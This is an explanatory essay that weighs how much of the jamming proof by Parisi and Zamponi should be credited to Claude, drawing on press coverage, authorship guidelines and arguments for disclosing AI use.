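Physicists used the formula for more than two decades before anyone proved it. In 2003 Francesco Guerra showed that it bounds the true free energy from one side, and in 2006 Michel Talagrand published a proof of the bound from the other side, so the formula gives the free energy exactly. Dmitry Panchenko later proved that the states form groups within groups for a broad class of such models. All three reached Parisi's results by other means and did not justify the replica method.

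Parisi and Zamponi cite Talagrand and Panchenko's work as what would need to be extended to hard spheres. The precedent is encouraging, since the rigorous proofs confirmed Parisi's formula unchanged. But Guerra's method gradually replaces the magnet's random couplings with those of a simpler system and tracks the change in free energy. It does not carry over directly to hard spheres, because they have no random couplings and their disorder comes from the spheres' own positions. The perceptron might be easier to start with, because it has the same equations for the exponents and its constraints are random from the outset.

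## How much of the idea was Claude's

Claude found the decisive step in the jamming proof. The physicists posed the question and judged whether the answer was correct, and they and Claude both worked on completing the argument. People can mean any of these contributions when they say someone supplied the key idea of a proof, and much of the disagreement about credit comes from people having different ones in mind.

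### Who did which part

Claude depended on physicists for the question. In 2014, after reducing a problem about packed spheres to two differential equations and a condition on integrals, five physicists noticed that a + b = 1. The relation remained unproved, and Parisi decided to give it to a language model. But the equations and the conjecture had been in print for more than a decade, so another reader of the 2014 paper could have asked a model the same question.

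Claude proposed the decisive step, which was to multiply the equation for p₁ by f(1 − f). Parisi and Zamponi write that they had never tried this approach. Without Claude they would probably still have only the numerical evidence, though Zamponi thinks a mathematician who specialises in such equations might eventually have found the proof.

Claude derived the identity and wrote the first draft, Zamponi found the faulty argument for f ≥ 0, and Parisi planned the repair. Once they had the test function, the physicists could have done the remaining page or so of algebra themselves. Claude, working alone, would have left the faulty argument in the proof. It might have found the error if asked to check its work, but Parisi and Zamponi do not report trying this.

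The physicists also judged whether the proof was correct. Claude's judgement was evidently not good enough for this, because it had presented the faulty argument as part of a finished proof.

Finding the step was the only one of these tasks that the physicists had failed at for a decade, which is the main reason to call the key idea Claude's.

### The case for crediting Claude

Parisi and Zamponi give Claude most of the credit for the derivation, and Zamponi told Physics World that the "core intuition" was the AI's. They are in the best position to judge, since they wrote the prompts and knew what they had already tried. They also had some reason to play down Claude's part, because crediting it meant admitting that they had overlooked a fairly simple proof in their own equations.

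Parisi and Zamponi had mixed incentives when describing Claude's role. Newspapers covered a technical identity about exponents largely because an AI was involved, and a larger role for the AI made a better story. But they made their claim about Claude's role in the same paper that directs readers to the full conversations, where anyone could find evidence against it.

Comparing what Parisi and Zamponi had before and after the conversations leads to the same conclusion. They had lacked the test function, and nearly everything else in the proof dated from 2014 or was standard.

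Zamponi also calls generative AI a "telescope for the mind", which suggests a more modest role, since Galileo gets the credit for discovering Jupiter's moons and his telescope does not. The comparison fits the choice of problem better than it fits the proof. Parisi chose the problem, as Galileo chose where to point his telescope. But Galileo also had to work out that the specks of light he saw were circling Jupiter, whereas Claude gave the physicists an argument, and their part was to recognise that its central idea was right.

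### The case for crediting the physicists

The best-known statement of the opposite view is an Italian headline, "L'IA ha avuto l'idea ma io l'ho instradata" (roughly, "The AI had the idea, but I set it on the right track"), in which "I" is Parisi. The news aggregator Zazoom copied it on 2 July 2026 from the education site Orizzonte Scuola, which based its article on an interview Parisi gave to the newspaper La Repubblica. La Repubblica ran the interview on 1 July under a different headline, "Con l'IA ho risolto un problema decennale" ("With AI I solved a ten-year-old problem"), so the first headline may be Parisi's own words or an editor's summary of what he said.

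Either way, the first half of the sentence credits the AI with the idea. The sentence is consistent with the preprint, although it puts more weight on the guidance. La Repubblica introduced the interview with a picture of two colleagues at a table who exchanged ideas and corrected each other. Avico goes further and counts Claude as the third member of a "trio".

There is a good argument that the guidance mattered. After the numerical work, the conversation contained everything a proof would need and little to distract from it. If Parisi had simply asked why a + b = 1 in the theory of jamming, Claude would first have had to recall or reconstruct the theory and pick out the relevant equations. Later, when the argument for f ≥ 0 failed, Parisi pointed Claude to a different set of equations.

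However, the guidance can't have included the test function, because the physicists did not know it. A teacher who leads a student to a known answer can claim a share in finding it, but Parisi could only lead Claude to the problem, because he didn't know how to get from there to the proof.

Parisi and Zamponi do not report testing whether Claude would find the idea without the preparation. Someone could test this by giving Claude Opus 4.7 the two equations and the condition D = 2N in a new conversation, without the earlier numerical work, and asking for a proof. If the model usually proposed f(1 − f), the preparation would have contributed little to the idea, but if it rarely did, Parisi's claim to have set it on the right track would be much stronger.

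Others might give most of the credit to the people who put the problem into a form that a model could work on. Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, offers some support for this view in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026). When evaluating a paper, Guo would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce and credit people with whatever indispensable work remains. That work includes choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or reformulation, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the mathematics.

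The 2014 reduction of jamming to two differential equations was a decisive reformulation of the problem. It took a long calculation in infinitely many dimensions, and without it there would have been no equation to multiply by a test function. But the physicists had the equations for more than a decade and still could not find the proof, which required a further idea.

Guo's rule also can't determine who had the idea, because it measures how much human credit is left in a paper after subtracting whatever a model could have done, even if a person did it by hand. If Zamponi had found f(1 − f) on his own in 2026, the rule would still have subtracted it, provided that standard tools could find it too. In 2014, when no such tools existed, the same step would have earned full credit. The rule can be useful to a hiring committee even though it makes the value of a step depend on the year.

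### Bucci's argument about discovery

According to the headline of Bucci's article in the newspaper Il Foglio, the AI proves a theorem, but the mathematician explains why it works. Bucci asks what "discovery" means when a language model takes part. He describes the model's strength as generating propositions under guidance and constraints. People set the first constraints when they write the prompt and supply the definitions, the equations and the goal.

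A model produces many plausible statements, and there is a strong case that one becomes a discovery only when someone establishes that it is true. Claude's first draft contained both the correct identity and the invalid argument for f ≥ 0. Both looked like mathematics, and the physicists had to check them to tell which was right. If discovery includes knowing that one has found something, this one was complete only after Zamponi and Parisi had done that checking.

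But people also make discoveries under constraints others have set. A supervisor may give a doctoral student a problem, the equations and a good reason to believe the answer. If the student finds the proof and the supervisor corrects a mistake in it, mathematicians normally say the student had the idea. If needing correction ruled this out, no one whose work a referee had corrected could claim a discovery.

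The headline's point about explanation is only partly true of this proof. Parisi and Zamponi explain that the result matters for physics because it shows that two kinds of marginal stability lead to the same relations between exponents, but they don't explain why f(1 − f) is the right choice.

### Minor errors or many

How much of the finished proof belongs to Claude depends partly on how much correction the first draft needed, and press accounts differ on this. Physics World describes the errors as minor, Live Science mentions "some errors", and Lee, writing for Gizmodo, reports "a lot of errors". The press statement that Lee quotes mentions errors and several rounds of revision, but not how many errors there were or how serious they were, so "a lot" may be Lee's inference from the number of rounds. Parisi and Zamponi write of "some inconsistencies".

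These accounts may all be correct, since a draft can contain many errors that are all minor. It is also hard to judge how serious an error is. The one in the lower bound was only a wrong sign, but it left the proof without a bound it needed.

Even if Claude made many errors, it would still have supplied the decisive step, because the identity survived the corrections and Zamponi recognised the idea behind it on his first reading. Many errors would, however, weaken the claim that the model derived the proof "essentially" by itself, because the physicists would then have done more of the work of turning the idea into a finished proof.

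### Retrieval or creativity

A language model is trained on far more mathematics than any physicist has read, so it is unclear whether Claude came up with the idea or found it in existing work. Lee cites Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, who says AI is good at searching the literature and finding patterns that people may have missed. Lee thinks something similar happened with the jamming proof.

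Claude is unlikely to have copied the proof itself. Parisi and Zamponi had followed the subject from the start and knew of no such argument. The earlier derivation of a + b = 1, in the 2017 paper on the perceptron, joins different regimes of the theory and does not use a test function.

Mathematicians who study travelling fronts, however, had long used the method. Claude most likely applied a known technique to a problem on which nobody had tried it. People often get ideas this way, and they usually get credit for seeing that the technique fits.

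Zamponi considers the question moot. He told Live Science that he and Parisi "could not see the path forward, and Claude did". He also says that working with AI makes him reconsider what he means by reasoning, intuition and creativity. Treating the question as moot is reasonable for a physicist who wants a proof, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether its author remembered the method or invented it.

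The answer matters more for crediting other people. If Claude drew on particular papers about fronts, the people who wrote them contributed to the proof without anyone knowing it. Parisi and Zamponi cite the 1937 papers behind the Fisher–KPP equation and textbooks on the maximum principle, but they cite no earlier use of a test function like theirs. Many physicists would consider the method too basic to need a citation. Still, no one, including Parisi and Zamponi, can tell from the finished proof which texts, if any, Claude drew on.

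How much of the idea was Claude's also matters for predicting where a model will help. If Claude's strength is matching known techniques to new problems, it should do well when the equations are complete and the right technique is already in the literature, and worse when someone first has to decide what the equations are.

### A project in which Zamponi supplied most of the ideas

Zamponi's next project fits this pattern, though it is only one case. It concerns random sequential addition, in which spheres land at random and stay fixed. The packing fills up, whereas in jamming the particles keep rearranging until the whole system locks at once. Cars parking at random along a kerb are a one-dimensional example, and on average they fill about 75% of it before no more fit. Zamponi told Physics World that the process helps in studying the shape of empty spaces and is related to the search for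 good error-correcting codes, which protect data against faults in transmission.

AI has helped mainly with the code on this problem. Zamponi has had to supply most of the ideas himself, so he concludes that human guidance remains indispensable, "at least in this case".

The two problems differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. The jamming question came with a precise statement to prove, complete equations and strong numerical evidence. Zamponi does not describe the new project as starting from a single conjecture of that kind. He also hasn't said whether he is using the same model.

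Zamponi credits Claude with the central idea in the jamming proof, but himself with most of the ideas in the other project. This makes his account of the proof easier to believe, because a researcher carried away by the technology might credit it with ideas in every project.

### Two human authors

Parisi and Zamponi are the paper's only authors. They name Claude in the abstract and describe the model's work in the introduction. In the acknowledgements, they thank Patrick Charbonneau, Jorge Kurchan and Pierfrancesco Urbani, their co-authors from 2014, but not Claude.

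Parisi and Zamponi probably could not have listed Claude as an author. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), most publishers follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics that excludes AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Pennock's *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026) defends the same position on moral grounds. Pennock argues that an author must be able to answer for the work, so scientists who use an AI system have to supervise it, disclose what it did and respond to questions from other researchers and the public.

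The jamming paper wrongly claims that the equation for J has a family of solutions, although its result does not depend on that claim. Whether the claim came from Claude or from Parisi, only Parisi and Zamponi can be expected to publish a correction.

On 2 June 2026, the date on the preprint, a group of mathematicians and other scholars issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). They state that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans" and should not go to automated systems. More than 4,400 people have signed the declaration, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

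Parisi and Zamponi follow most of these recommendations. They disclose which models they used and for what, and they take responsibility for the result. But they depart from the rule on credit by writing that a model essentially derived the proof by itself. This gives the model credit even if it isn't listed as an author.

Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University who helped write the declaration, calls its rule a political statement in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, and does not claim that it follows from the concept of an author. Several mathematicians had told Harris that they hadn't signed because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. In August 2026, when OpenAI presented ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, it took a position on this question that conflicts with the declaration.

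AI companies differed in how they assigned credit during 2026. A paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended the choice to the Computational Complexity blog, arguing that the whole company had made the result possible and that it would be wrong to single out the people who wrote the prompts and checked the proof. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the announcement as the work of Alpöge "working with Claude".

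When a byline names a company, readers know who is responsible for the result but not who thought of it, because they can't tell the employees' work from the model's. Parisi and Zamponi put their own names on the paper and describe Claude's part in the text. That description is more useful than any list of authors to someone who wants to know where the idea came from.

### Why the physicists published the conversations

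Zamponi told Physics World that responsible use of AI tools requires transparency. He and Parisi believe that if an AI leads to a new idea, its "thought processes" should be on the public record. Zamponi also worries that language models encourage poor, pseudo-scientific papers and that reviewers will struggle to filter them out.

Kretschmer (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. The essay opens with an example that names the model, lists the tasks it performed, including checking facts, looking for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that a human did all the writing. Guo also favours disclosure by task, but thinks authors should normally describe what the tools did without advertising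 a particular product.

Nobody could repeat the jamming proof experiment without knowing which model to use. A summary alone would not settle the disputes about credit, because "minimal supervision" is the physicists' judgement and other people might judge the same 40 prompts differently. With the full text, readers can check whether any prompt mentioned a test function before Claude proposed one. If one did, the case for crediting Claude with the decisive step would be much weaker. Readers can also count the errors in the first draft and decide whether they were minor.

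A transcript records what the physicists and the model wrote, but not the computation behind the model's replies or what Parisi and Zamponi said to each other between prompts. It also gives referees more to read, and Zamponi fears they already have too much. A transcript with 40 prompts adds little, but if a proof took thousands of exchanges, few referees would read the whole record, and most would have to rely on a summary like Kretschmer's.
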